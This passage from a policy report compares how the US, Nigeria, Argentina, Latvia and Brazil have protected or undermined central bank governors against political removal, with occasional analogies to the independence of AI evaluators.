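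Miran took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning, so in his first months at the Fed he voted on interest rates while he could still expect to return to a job working for the president. A fixed term and a rule against dismissal over policy give little protection against that conflict of interest, because a governor protected from dismissal can still have reasons to please the president. Arthur Burns had at least left Nixon's White House before he joined the Fed. Miran may have sincerely believed that rates were too high. He voted for a lower rate than the majority at all six meetings he attended.

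The committee's structure explains why one appointment changed so little. Its twelve votes belong to the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents in rotation. Governors' full terms last 14 years, and one ends every two years, so a US president can normally fill two of the seven seats in a four-year term just by waiting for terms to expire. The US president has no part in choosing the Reserve Bank presidents. Their banks' directors select them and the Fed's board approves them, so a board majority loyal to the US president could eventually influence those votes too. The board reappointed eleven of the Reserve Bank presidents in December 2025, to terms ending in 2031.

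The chair has one vote, like every other member, but also sets the agenda and speaks for the committee. In recent decades the governors mostly voted with the chair. Warsh has already used his influence over procedure by announcing in October 2026 that some meetings would discuss strategy without deciding on interest rates (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026).

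Chairs usually leave the Fed when their term as chair ends, but Powell stayed on as a governor. His term in that role runs until January 2028. He first said he would not leave until the investigation was "well and truly over", and later said the administration's wider legal actions had left him "no choice but to stay".

Warsh, Trump's new chair, needed a seat as a governor, and because Powell kept his, Warsh took Miran's. Miran had been the governor who voted most consistently for rate cuts. Trump's appointees still held three of the seven seats, occupied by Warsh, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller. If Powell had left, Trump could have filled a fourth and had a majority.

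A former chair who remains on the board can become a rival source of authority. *Who really controls the Fed board?* (Williams, 2026) warned that Powell's presence and the lack of clear rules about who governs the board could lead to a power struggle, though the votes since May show little sign of one. Powell's presence also makes it easier for Trump to portray the Fed as a group of his opponents.

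### Interest rates and the president's demands

The Federal Reserve (2026) names the members who vote against each decision. In the table, Bowman, Waller, Miran and Cook are governors, and the others lead regional Reserve Banks.

| Meeting | Decision | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold at 4.25–4.5% | Bowman and Waller, for a cut |
| September 2025 | Cut to 4–4.25% | Miran, for a larger cut |
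| October 2025 | Cut to 3.75–4% | Miran, for a larger cut; Schmid, for no cut |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.5–3.75% | Miran, for a larger cut; Schmid and Goolsbee, for no cut |
| January 2026 | Hold | Miran and Waller, for a cut |
| March 2026 | Hold | Miran, for a cut |
| April 2026 | Hold | Miran, for a cut; Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, against hinting at future cuts |
| June 2026 | Hold | None |
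| July 2026 | Hold | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, for a rise |
| September 2026 | Rise to 3.75–4% | None |
| October 2026 | Hold | Cook and Hammack, for a rise |

In July 2025 Trump said the Fed's interest rate should be three percentage points lower. By December the Fed had cut it by three quarters of a point. The Federal Reserve (2025) attributed the first cut to slower job growth and a slight rise in unemployment, while noting that inflation had also gone up. The president's demands and the weaker job market both favoured cuts, so we cannot tell from the cuts alone which of them mattered.

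The case for further cuts weakened in 2026. Job growth kept pace with the workforce, and conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices. Consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. Trump still wanted lower rates, but on 16 September the committee unanimously raised them for the first time in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*).

Trump called the rate rise "a raise against Trump" (Pringle, 2026), but said he stood by Warsh. In December 2025, he had promised that nobody who disagreed with him would ever be Fed chair. He has often blamed governors appointed by Biden for high rates, but his own three appointees also voted for this rise. He may be tolerating from Warsh, his own choice of chair, a rise he would not have tolerated from Powell. If so, Warsh's vote tested the Fed's independence less severely than Powell's refusals in 2025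 did.

### Looking for a political effect

A standard formula gives a rough idea of where interest rates might have been without politics. The economist John Taylor proposed it in 1993:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%) + ½ × output gap

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. The table assumes a neutral real rate of 1%, close to Fed officials' recent estimates, and an output gap of zero. It uses the inflation measure the Fed targets. For October 2026, it uses economists' forecast of the September figure.

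| Date | Inflation | Formula | Middle of the Fed's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| December 2025 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| October 2026 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

In July 2025 the Fed's rate was about half a point above the formula, so some cuts were defensible on economic grounds, but not cuts to anywhere near the 1% Trump wanted. By December the rate was about half a point below the formula, which a weakening job market could explain. By October 2026 it was one and a half points below. Taylor's original version used a neutral rate of 2%, which would make every figure in the formula column a point higher.

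The gap of one and a half points shows that policy was loose, but the reason could be politics, caution or a mistake. The Romers found a deviation of about that size under Burns in late 1971, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the Romers measured Burns's policy against the Fed's own usual behaviour. The Fed often responds less to expensive energy than this formula prescribes, since higher interest rates don't produce more oil and an energy shock may fade before they take effect. In early 2022 the Fed was much further below the formula, when President Biden was not publicly demanding low rates.

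Every dissent in favour of lower rates came from a governor whom Trump had appointed. Until Cook's dissent in October 2026, every dissent in favour of tighter policy came from a Reserve Bank president, whom Trump cannot appoint. This suggests that appointments affect votes, but Reserve Bank presidents have often favoured tighter policy than governors, so some of the difference is probably unrelated to Trump.

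The hope of promotion may also influence votes. Waller was a candidate for chair when he voted for a cut on 28 January 2026. Trump announced his choice of Warsh two days later, and Waller voted with the majority at the next two meetings. But Waller had been arguing since mid-2025 that the job market needed lower rates, and the war had pushed up oil prices by March. A sincere change of mind would therefore explain his votes as well as ambition would.

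The October 2026 decision has the most suspicious timing. The committee left rates unchanged six days before the midterm elections, although inflation was well above target. The economist Laura Ullrich said the inflation data had only worsened since September (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). But investors had widely expected the Fed to wait, and Warsh said the committee wanted to see how the last rise was working. On the morning of the decision, traders put the chance of another rise in December at 86% (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). If pressure affected the October vote, it probably delayed a rise by one meeting.

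Cook dissented for the first time since joining the Fed in 2022, voting for an immediate interest rate rise. Trump's attempt to dismiss her evidently did not stop her from voting against his wishes, even with a hearing on her removal approaching.

The public's confidence in the Fed has weakened only a little. Ullrich said that inflation expectations had been creeping up, but thought it "pretty incredible" that they had stayed so stable after five years of above-target inflation.

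### The Democrats' Senate win

Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections and will control it from January 2027 until the final weeks of Trump's term. *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026) predicts that the new Senate will block any nominee it considers too close to the administration. Elizabeth Warren, who has called Warsh a "sock puppet" of the administration, is set to lead the Banking Committee. John Fetterman was the only Democrat who voted to confirm Warsh.

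Dismissing a governor is less useful to Trump because a US president cannot name even an acting Fed governor without the Senate, except during a long recess, which the Senate can avoid. Erdoğan could remove a Turkish central bank governor and install a successor with the same decree. If Trump dismissed Cook straight after her hearing on 14 December, the outgoing Republican Senate would have less than three weeks, including Christmas, to confirm a replacement.

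Waiting for terms to end will not help Trump much either. Powell's term as governor is the only one that expires before Trump leaves office, and the Federal Reserve Act lets governors stay after their terms end until a successor takes over. Miran relied on that rule when he voted in March and April 2026. Powell could do the same after January 2028 if the Senate has not confirmed a successor.

But the Senate cannot stop governors from leaving. Irwin suggests that Powell and the Biden appointees Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson may now feel freer to go, trusting the Senate to reject unsuitable successors. Vacancies alone, however, could give Trump's appointees a majority on the Board. If Powell resigned and Trump succeeded in removing Cook, they would hold three of the five remaining seats without the Senate confirming anyone. They would not necessarily vote as Trump wished, since all three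 supported the interest-rate rise in September. The five Reserve Bank presidents and the other two governors would still outnumber them on interest rates, but Trump's appointees could decide who fills any vacant Reserve Bank presidency.

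## Protected governors forced out in Nigeria and Argentina

Donald Trump needs the Senate's consent to replace a Fed governor but not to dismiss one. Nigerian and Argentine law gave the legislature a role in dismissing a central bank governor, but presidents in both countries still forced one out, in disputes unrelated to interest rates. Lamido Sanusi of Nigeria had reported that the state oil company was holding back public money. Martín Redrado of Argentina had refused to hand over the central bank's dollars to pay the government's debts.

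### An accusation against the state oil company

The Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC) sold almost half of the country's oil. *Inside NNPC Oil Sales* (Sayne, Gillies and Katsouris, 2015) describes those sales as the government's largest source of revenue. In September 2013 Sanusi wrote to President Goodluck Jonathan that NNPC had sold $65 billion of crude oil for the government between January 2012 and July 2013 but had paid over only $15.2 billion, leaving $49.8 billion unaccounted for.

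Sanusi's first figure was badly wrong. BusinessDay reported that the central bank compared records with NNPC and two ministries, and all four agreed that $47 billion had reached the treasury. Sanusi lowered his estimate to $20 billion and explained it to lawmakers in early February 2014, according to VOA. On 13 February senators ordered a forensic audit to find out where the money had gone (Reuters, *Senate orders audit of oil billions unaccounted for*, 2014). Jonathan suspended Sanusi a week later.

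### Suspension instead of removal

The *Central Bank of Nigeria Act, 2007* (Official Gazette, 2007) gives the governor a five-year term. Section 11 lists grounds for losing the post, including bankruptcy, a criminal conviction and "serious misconduct" in the job. The president may also remove the governor, but only with the support of two thirds of the Senate. The section does not mention a president suspending a governor.

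Vanguard printed the letter suspending Sanusi in *FG predicates Sanusi's suspension on loss of confidence* (2014). In it, Anyim Pius Anyim, the secretary to the government, wrote that Jonathan had lost confidence in Sanusi's ability to lead the bank. Anyim accused the bank of ignoring public procurement law, spending 163 billion naira on projects around the country without legal authority, and financial recklessness in 2012. Some of the charges were specific enough to need an answer. One was that the bank claimed to have paid the company that prints Nigeria's banknotes 38 billion naira in a year when the company's entire turnover was 29 billion. Anyim cited a law for sending a copy of the letter to the Financial Reporting Council, Nigeria's accounting regulator, but none for the suspension. Sanusi rejected the charges and published a detailed reply.

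The Financial Reporting Council had made many of these complaints in a report dated 7 June 2013, three months before Sanusi's letter about NNPC, so Jonathan's officials had not invented them to punish him for it. But Jonathan did not act on the report for eight months, until a week after the Senate ordered its audit. The council had also advised him to use either the removal power or the misconduct clause, according to Nairametrics' *This Is The So Callled FRCN Report* (2014), but he used neither. He may have doubted that two thirds of the senators would vote to remove a man whose allegations they were still investigating.

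Suspending Sanusi gave Jonathan most of what removing him would have. Sanusi's term was due to end on 1 June, so an investigation lasting a little over three months would be enough to keep him out for good. Jonathan instructed Sarah Alade, the most senior deputy governor, to take over, without a Senate vote. The authorities also confiscated Sanusi's passport, according to Brookings' *Africa in the News*.

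Sanusi sued over his suspension, but on 20 May, three months after it began, Justice Gabriel Kolawole of the Federal High Court declined to hear the case. He reasoned that the central bank is a federal agency, so its governor was a federal employee and the suit was an employment dispute, which belonged in the National Industrial Court. The Federal High Court could have heard the case of an official whose post the constitution protects, but Sanusi's post rested only on a statute. Kolawole did not rule on whether the suspension was lawful. He transferred the case and urged the other court to act quickly because Sanusi had 12 days left in his term, Nairametrics reported. Sanusi appealed on 28 May (*Sanusi Appeals Federal High Court Judgment Declining Jurisdiction to Hear Suspension Suit*, 2014). By then, even an immediate victory could have returned him to office for only a few days.

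### What the auditors found

Nigeria's auditor-general hired the accounting firm PwC in June 2014 to examine the same 19 months. PwC's *Investigative Forensic Audit into the Allegations of Unremitted Funds* (2015) gives larger totals for both revenue and remittances than Sanusi's testimony did, but the gap between them is close to his revised estimate.

| Estimate | Oil revenue | Reached the treasury | Difference |
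|---|---|---|---|
| Sanusi, September 2013 | $65bn | $15.2bn | $49.8bn |
| Sanusi, February 2014 | $67bn | $47bn | $20bn |
| PwC, February 2015 | $69.3bn | $50.8bn | $18.5bn |

NNPC claimed to have spent the money on legitimate costs and did not deny keeping it. The largest items were $8.7 billion for fuel subsidies, $5.1 billion that stayed with a subsidiary, the Nigerian Petroleum Development Company (NPDC), and $2.8 billion for salaries and other running costs. With smaller items, the total was $0.7 billion more than the shortfall, so by its own account NNPC had overpaid the treasury.

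Several of these explanations are weak. The kerosene subsidy accounted for $3.4 billion, but an earlier president had ordered it ended in 2009, and the 2012 and 2013 budgets contained no money for it. The order never appeared in the official gazette, so its legal force is uncertain. NNPC presented the $2.8 billion in running costs only in January 2015, after PwC had submitted a first report and the auditor-general had sent PwC back to hear NNPC's response. NNPC had included the costs of its loss-making subsidiaries but left out the profits of the others.

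PwC concluded that NNPC and NPDC should refund at least $1.48 billion, or $4.29 billion if the government rejected the late costs. The auditors also wrote that the law seemed to have given NNPC a "blank" cheque. They had no access to NPDC's managers or full accounts and gave no assurance about the documents others supplied. NRGI, a research group that studies oil and mining revenues, called the result more of a revenue reconciliation than a forensic audit. Sanusi's *Unanswered questions on Nigeria's missing oil revenue billions* put the amount diverted at about $12.5 billion.

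Sanusi was therefore right that NNPC had withheld nearly $20 billion. The audit could not settle whether the company was entitled to withhold the money or how much of it anyone stole. Sayne and colleagues found that NNPC routinely withheld money in this way, keeping about $6 billion a year from one category of oil alone between 2010 and 2013. The practice continued under the next president. In the second half of 2015, only $2.1 billion of $6 billion in oil sales reached the treasury, according to NRGI's *NNPC Still Holds 'Blank Check'*.

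Sanusi resembled an AI evaluator more than any governor dismissed over interest rates did. A governor who refuses to cut rates is making a policy choice, and a president can honestly prefer a different one. Sanusi had reported a fact about a company that the government relied on for money, and what Jonathan wanted had no bearing on whether it was true. He also had to work partly from the company's own figures, as an evaluator often would. His initial mistake made his claim easier to attack, and according to SweetCrudeReports, the Senate committee that investigated it could not see how he had arrived at $49.8 billion. But Jonathan could get rid of Sanusi without refuting the finding, because the official grounds concerned the central bank's own contracts and accounts.

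The Senate had already taken up the finding, so the suspension did not suppress it, though it may have given the government more time. PwC delivered its final report in February 2015, but the presidency released it only in late April (Trust Radio, *Report suggesting NNPC to refund FG $1.48bn raises dust*, 2015), 14 months after the suspension and after Jonathan had lost an election.

### The same device in 2023

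Godwin Emefiele became governor after Sanusi's departure. In June 2023 a new president, Bola Tinubu, suspended Emefiele as well, again without a Senate vote. The official reasons were an investigation of Emefiele's office and planned reforms of the financial sector, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *What the Law Says About the Suspension of the CBN Governor*.

The state security service had been investigating a large lending programme that Emefiele started. It detained him, and six weeks later prosecutors charged him with illegally possessing a shotgun and ammunition. They withdrew that case, but the financial crimes agency then arrested him for further questioning. Emefiele had not reported on a national champion, and nothing in the official reasons suggests a dispute over a finding.

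His case also shows why the law should allow suspension, since a governor under serious criminal investigation should not control the bank's records or staff. But the law should also limit how long a suspension can last, and Nigeria's did not. One more sentence in the law could have ended any suspension after 30 days unless two thirds of the Senate voted for removal. Jonathan would then have had to win that vote in March 2014 or reinstate Sanusi. The legislature added no such limit in the nine years before Tinubu suspended Emefiele.

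That would still have left a second gap, because Section 11 ends the term of a governor who is "guilty of a serious misconduct" without specifying who decides guilt. A president who could not suspend Sanusi might have declared him guilty and treated the post as vacant, much as Erdoğan acted in Turkey without waiting for a court to find grounds for dismissal. The act should have assigned the decision on guilt to a court or the Senate.

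Court delays are harder to prevent by rewriting the law. The act could have named a court and set a deadline for its ruling, but Kolawole relied partly on how the constitution divides cases between courts, which an ordinary statute cannot change. A simpler remedy would be to add any period of unlawful suspension to the governor's term, so that the president would gain less by letting the term run out during the lawsuit.

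### Argentina's emergency decree

On 14 December 2009, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered Argentina's central bank to pay $6.6 billion of its $48 billion in reserves into a new fund for repaying government debt. In exchange, the bank would receive a Treasury note that it could not sell, so it would in effect be lending the government the money.

Redrado, the bank's president, refused. Euromoney's *Argentina* reports that he feared for the bank's autonomy and worried that creditors who had rejected an earlier debt restructuring could seize the money. He said he would wait for Congress to approve the transfer when its summer recess ended in March, according to RNZ. Fernández argued that setting the money aside would reassure lenders and make borrowing cheaper.

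The government had a serious legal argument. Fernández had issued a decree of necessity and urgency, which has the force of law until both houses of Congress reject it. The central bank's head of legal affairs warned that an official who disobeyed it might be committing a crime. If every official could ignore laws they considered unconstitutional, no government could function. But the constitution allows these decrees only when exceptional circumstances rule out ordinary legislation, and debts with known due dates do not fit that condition well.

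On 7 January 2010, after Redrado refused to resign, Fernández dismissed him with a second emergency decree. Article 9 of the bank's charter allowed the executive to remove him for misconduct or breach of duty, but only after hearing the advice of a commission of senior members of Congress. The decree exempted his dismissal from that step on the grounds that Congress was in recess, some committees had not yet chosen the chairs who would sit on the commission, and the advice would not have been binding.

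A committee majority loyal to Fernández defended the decree in Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día Nº 117* (2010), partly by citing a dismissal in 2001. It noted that a pro-government senator had chaired the commission in that case, and that Fernández lacked such support. The majority thus came close to admitting that she skipped the commission because she was unsure how it would answer.

Judge María José Sarmiento suspended both decrees the next day, and Redrado returned to the bank shortly afterwards, according to AP's *Judge blocks bid to fire Argentine bank chief*. No American judge acted that quickly for Lisa Cook. On 11 January Sarmiento turned the emergency proceedings into an ordinary trial, which helped Redrado by slowing the government's appeals.

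The judge's decision to restore Redrado did not keep him in office for long. According to the dates in Euromoney's *The end of the Redrado era* (2010), the government warned him on 22 January not to enter the bank, and police kept him out two days later. The commission that Fernández had bypassed met on 26 January and heard Redrado on the 28th. He announced his resignation on the 29th, three weeks after the judge's decision, and the commission backed his dismissal on 3 February.

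The commission finished in just over a week, during the recess that had supposedly made consulting it impossible. A charter requiring it to meet at any time of year would have removed that excuse. But Redrado would probably have lost his job anyway, because the commission sided with the president. Making its advice binding would not have helped him, though it might protect a governor with more support in Congress.

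The emergency decree was a deeper problem, because a decree with the force of law can make an exception to any ordinary statute, however well drafted. Argentina's constitution bans such decrees on criminal law, taxes, elections and political parties. Lawmakers could have reliably protected the central bank from these decrees only by adding it to that list, which would have required a constitutional amendment.

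### How the reserves left the bank

Fernández chose Mercedes Marcó del Pont, the head of a state-owned bank and a former congresswoman, to succeed Redrado. LatinFinance's *Argentina Names Kirchner Friend to Lead CBank* (2010) described her as a Kirchner loyalist. Sarmiento's order still blocked the transfer of reserves until Congress considered it.

On 1 March, in her speech opening the new session of Congress, Fernández announced that she had repealed the December decree and replaced it. Marval's *Use of the Central Bank reserves in Argentina* (2010), a law firm's account, describes two new decrees. One assigned $2.2 billion to debts owed to international organisations, which existing law allowed the bank's reserves to cover. The other, an emergency decree like the December one, assigned $4.4 billion to private bondholders. The total and the purposes were unchanged, but the part with a sound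 legal basis no longer depended on the rest.

With Redrado gone, the central bank transferred the $4.4 billion. Another judge, Claudia Rodríguez Vidal, immediately froze the money. On 30 March an appeals court released it, reasoning that the original lawsuit had become moot when Fernández repealed the December decree. Fernández had escaped a court order by repealing the decree it covered and issuing a nearly identical one. A court could prevent this by wording its order to cover any transfer for the same purpose, so judges are better placed to fix the problem than the people who draft a central bank's charter.

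The law had delayed the payment by three and a half months. Fernández wanted the reserves for debts falling due throughout 2010, so waiting until the end of March hurt her much less than it would have hurt a president who needed lower interest rates before an election.

### The rewritten charter

In March 2012 Argentina's Congress changed the central bank's charter. The lower house passed the government's bill by 142 votes to 84, and the Senate made it law. The bank's main duty had been to preserve the value of the currency. The new charter also required it to promote financial stability, employment and economic development with social equity. The law raised the amount the bank could lend to the government, and legislators doubled the proposed increase at the last moment.

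The lending rule mattered more than the broader mandate, which does not by itself end a bank's independence, since the Fed also has to pursue employment. In 2010 Redrado could object that the government was taking money without Congress's approval. After 2012 a governor who resisted a loan within the new limits could not have made that argument, and Fernández's successors inherited the same access to the bank's money.

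The next government also inherited the removal power, and used Article 9 to dismiss Pedro Biscay, a director with close ties to Fernández's movement. His term was due to run until 2019, according to La Nación's *El Gobierno removió por decreto al último director kirchnerista del BCRA*.

No wording in the old charter could have stopped the 2012 reform, because the charter was an ordinary law. A constitutional rule, or a constitutional requirement for a larger majority, would have made the change harder. President Javier Milei's government has since proposed a bill to reverse the reform. It would make preserving the currency's value the bank's primary mission again and ban lending to the Treasury. Two committees of the lower house reported on the bill in August 2026 (Cámara de Diputados, *Orden del Día Nº 211*, 2026). If it becomes law, a later majority could undo it as easily as Fernández's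 majority undid the old charter.

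## Governors whose protection held in Latvia and Brazil

Goodluck Jonathan suspended Lamido Sanusi until Sanusi's term had almost run out, and no court stopped the suspension. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the central bank governor from his post, also without dismissing him, but a court outside Latvia cancelled the order and he returned to work. In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva spent two years attacking a governor he had inherited, but never tried to remove him.

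### The order against Latvia's governor

In February 2018 the anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of taking a bribe in 2013 to help Trasta Komercbanka, a private bank that later lost its licence. It released him on 19 February but ordered him to stop acting as governor, post bail, and ask permission before leaving the country. A Riga court rejected his appeal within four days, according to Smits's *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (2020).

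Latvia uses the euro, so its governor sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the whole euro area. The case had no visible connection to those rates, so it shows whether the law could reverse a removal but is little evidence of what happens when a government badly wants different decisions.

The protection comes from Article 14.2 of the statute of the European System of Central Banks, which links the ECB with the national central banks of the European Union. A governor's term must last at least five years, and a country may dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Turkey's grounds for dismissal were at least as narrow, but Article 14.2 also lets the governor or the ECB's Governing Council challenge a dismissal directly at the EU's Court of Justice. The provision had been in force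 since 1993, and nobody had used it before.

Rimšēvičs sued in March 2018, and the ECB did the same three weeks later. The ECB's separate right to sue is valuable because a governor may be too frightened or too tired to fight the government alone, a point Smits made in 1997.

### Why a court in Luxembourg could act

Latvia argued that Article 14.2 did not apply because only parliament could dismiss the governor, and the anti-corruption office had merely kept him away from work while it investigated. The vice-governor, who had the same legal guarantees, could do the job in the meantime. Latvia also said that the EU court had no power to review measures taken by national criminal investigators.

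On 26 February 2019 the judges ruled that even a temporary ban counts as relieving a governor from office. Latvian law allowed the ban to last 22 months, which would have covered almost exactly the rest of Rimšēvičs's term. If temporary measures were exempt from review, a government could also impose one after another. The ban was also a means of pressure, since Latvia had indicated that it might lift it depending on how the governor behaved. Nigeria's central bank law had no comparable protection against suspension.

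The judges also had to choose a remedy. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised them, recommended only a declaration that Latvia had broken the rules, which was all the ECB had asked for. Latvia would then have had to lift the ban itself. The Court instead annulled the ban with immediate effect, reasoning that a declaration would have left the governor's protection dependent on the national authorities.

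Costa (2019) questioned whether the Court could annul a national act, since that is a matter for the member states unless the EU treaties explicitly provide otherwise. Article 14.2 says only that a decision "may be referred" to the Court, so the objection has some merit. But Rimšēvičs had only ten months left in his term, and if the Court had only declared the act unlawful, a government that wanted him gone could have spent most of that time deciding how to comply.

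Latvia's government could not change the treaties alone or dismiss the judges in Luxembourg. It could still have disobeyed their ruling, because the EU court has no police to enforce it. In Argentina, police kept Martín Redrado out of the central bank two weeks after a judge had restored him. Latvia complied, and by Smits's account Rimšēvičs was soon taking part in the Governing Council's votes again. A government that cared less about its standing in the EU, or was more determined to remove the governor, might not have complied.

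The Court was also slow. Rimšēvičs was out of office for just over a year, while Lisa Cook has remained in office throughout. In July 2018 the Court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name a substitute for the Governing Council, which restored Latvia's vote but did not return him to office.

### The missing evidence and the later conviction

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country may need to suspend a governor during a criminal investigation, for instance to stop the governor from obstructing it. Under the test in the Court's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), there must be "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. The ECB had wanted a stricter rule, under which only a conviction or exceptional circumstances would justify suspension. A hearing could provide the notice and chance to respond that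 American justices required in Cook's case, but it wouldn't be enough to pass the Court's test.

Latvia failed even this moderate test. It first refused to share the investigators' material, citing the confidentiality of criminal proceedings. After the Court's president demanded the documents behind the ban at the hearing, Latvia sent 44. The judges found no evidence of bribery in any of them and turned down a late offer to send more.

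Latvian courts have since found Rimšēvičs guilty. LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* gives the prosecutors' account. In 2010 a shareholder of Trasta Komercbanka offered to pay for a holiday in Kamchatka, Russia, in return for his help with the banking regulator. In 2012 Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000, half of it in advance, for further help. He received only the advance, because some of the regulator's decisions still went against the bank. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, as Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reported. Rimšēvičs denies the charges and says that nobody has proved when, where or for what anyone paid him.

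The EU court had thus reinstated a governor who, two national courts later found, had taken bribes in office. He was already facing charges when he returned, and he helped govern the euro for ten months. His successor, Mārtiņš Kazāks, called the affair a major blow to the bank's and the country's reputation, according to Baltic News' *Rimsevics case was a major reputational blow for central bank and Latvia*. The head of an AI evaluator might face similar temptations, since a favourable finding could be worth far more to a developer than a regulator's goodwill was to a Latvian bank.

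The judges in 2019 could assess only what Latvia gave them, so the conviction does not show that they were wrong. LA.LV reports that the investigation began when two representatives of the bank came forward. Both had allegedly taken part in paying the bribes but escaped prosecution because they reported them. According to Courthouse News, Rimšēvičs told the Court that investigators had dropped a criminal case against his accuser in exchange for the accusation. Testimony from such witnesses needs careful checking, and the trial court later asked the police to investigate one of the two for giving false evidence. Their testimony might still have amounted to "sufficient indications" if Latvia had disclosed it in time. A procedure for showing sensitive evidence to the judges in private would have reduced the risk of reinstating a corrupt governor without weakening protection for honest governors.

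Requiring a conviction, as the ECB preferred, would have increased that risk, because the first verdict came almost six years after Rimšēvičs's arrest and four years after his term ended. But his office never protected him from trial. When he later claimed immunity for his acts as governor, the EU court ruled against him, as Central Banking's *Former Latvian governor must face prosecution, court rules* reported.

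### Brazil's autonomy law

Until 2021 a Brazilian president could replace the central bank governor at any time, and new presidents normally chose a new one. The autonomy law, *Lei Complementar nº 179, de 24 de fevereiro de 2021* (Congresso Nacional, 2021), ended that. The Senate passed the bill by 56 votes to 12, Brasil de Fato reported, and President Jair Bolsonaro signed it. Lula's Workers' Party and another left-wing party asked the Supreme Court to strike it down, but the court upheld it in August 2021.

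The governor's four-year term now begins in the third year of each presidential term, so every new president spends two years with a governor chosen under the previous one. The other eight board members also serve four years, and two of their terms begin in each year of the presidency. A president who fills every seat on schedule has two appointees on the nine-member board by the end of the first year, four by the end of the second and seven by the end of the third.

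The law allows dismissal on four grounds: the official's own request, an incapacitating illness, a conviction for certain offences, and "proven and recurrent" failure to achieve the bank's objectives. To use the last ground, the president needs a proposal from the National Monetary Council and the approval of an absolute majority of the Senate (41 of 81 members). If the governor's post becomes vacant, the longest-serving director takes over until the Senate approves a successor, so a president cannot install a loyalist in the meantime.

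The type of law also matters. A Brazilian president can issue decrees that take effect at once, but the constitution bans them on subjects it reserves for complementary laws. The autonomy law is a complementary law, which Congress can change only by an absolute majority of each house. Lula therefore could not have exempted himself from the dismissal procedure by decree, as Cristina Fernández de Kirchner did in Argentina.

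The law gives weaker protection to the bank's resources and its inflation target. It describes the bank as financially autonomous but keeps it within the federal systems for budgets and staff, which leaves the government some influence over its resources. The National Monetary Council sets the inflation target, and its members are the finance minister, the planning minister and the governor. The two ministers work for the president, who can use their votes to change the target lawfully.

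### Lula's campaign against Campos Neto

When Lula took office in January 2023, he inherited Bolsonaro's choice of central bank governor, Roberto Campos Neto, whose term ran until the end of 2024. The bank's policy rate was 13.75%, and inflation was a little under 6%. Few countries had a higher real interest rate, so Lula had an economic case for complaining. He called the rates "shameful" (Ayres and Caram, *Brazil central bank autonomy becomes political punching bag for Lula*) and the autonomy law "nonsense" (Bloomberg Línea, *Brazil Swap Rates Rise as President Lula da Silva Expands Criticism*).

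| Meeting | Policy rate | Vote | Members Lula had appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Held at 13.75% | Unanimous | 0 |
| August 2023 | Cut to 13.25% | 5–4, the minority for a smaller cut | 2 |
| May 2024 | Cut to 10.5% | 5–4, the minority for a larger cut | 4 |
| June 2024 | Held at 10.5% | Unanimous | 4 |
| December 2024 | Raised to 12.25% | Unanimous | 4 |
| June 2025 | Raised to 15% | Unanimous | 7 |

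Brazil's central bank kept its interest rate unchanged in the first half of 2023. After its seventh hold in a row, in June, Lula accused the board of "fighting with Brazilian society", Central Banking's *Latin America* reported. The bank made its first cut in August. Campos Neto and Lula's two new directors voted for half a point, while four colleagues wanted only a quarter. Inflation had fallen to about 3% by June, from almost 12% a year earlier, and that alone made a cut easy to justify, although Campos Neto's vote could have been a concession to the president.

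The law's staggered terms decided the May 2024 vote. All four of Lula's appointees wanted another half-point cut, but the five members he had inherited outvoted them. The minority reasonably argued that the bank should keep to what it had signalled in March, but investors saw a board split by who had appointed each member, and expected a future Lula majority to be soft on inflation. Traders priced in higher long-term interest rates, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

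On 18 June, Lula said in a radio interview that Campos Neto had a political side and was working to harm the country. Azedo (2024) reports that Lula also objected to Campos Neto's relationship with Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo state and an ally of Bolsonaro's. A central banker who appears close to an opposition politician invites the charge of taking sides. On 19 June, all nine members, including Lula's four, voted to stop cutting rates. One of the four, Gabriel Galípolo, said afterwards that there was "value" in consensus. The investors' reaction in May had probably influenced Lula's appointees more than his words had.

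### Galípolo's rate rises

Galípolo had been deputy to Lula's finance minister before joining the board in 2023. He was the obvious candidate to replace Campos Neto, so he had the same reason to please the president as Christopher Waller had at the Fed. Yet he voted to hold rates in June and July 2024, and to raise them from September. Lula nominated him in August, the Senate approved him in October, and he became governor in January 2025.

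The rate rose another 2.75 percentage points in Galípolo's first six months, to 15%, the highest since 2006 and above the level that Lula had called shameful. The board had announced the first two rises, of one point each, in December while Campos Neto was still in charge, so they are weak evidence about Galípolo as governor. Lula used this to defend him, saying that a new governor could not change course overnight. The new board, on which Lula's appointees held seven of the nine seats, decided on the further rises in May and June 2025. The rate was still 15% in January 2026, at the start of an election year, when the bank signalled that cuts would begin in March.

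Galípolo may have been tougher because people expected him to be soft. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that lacks credibility causes more unemployment when it keeps inflation down, and a governor close to the president has to earn the credibility that a hostile one already has. Lula also had less to gain from attacking Galípolo. He could blame Campos Neto's rates on Bolsonaro, but he had picked Galípolo himself. As with Donald Trump's tolerance of Kevin Warsh's rate rise, this makes Galípolo's record a weaker test of independence than Campos Neto's.

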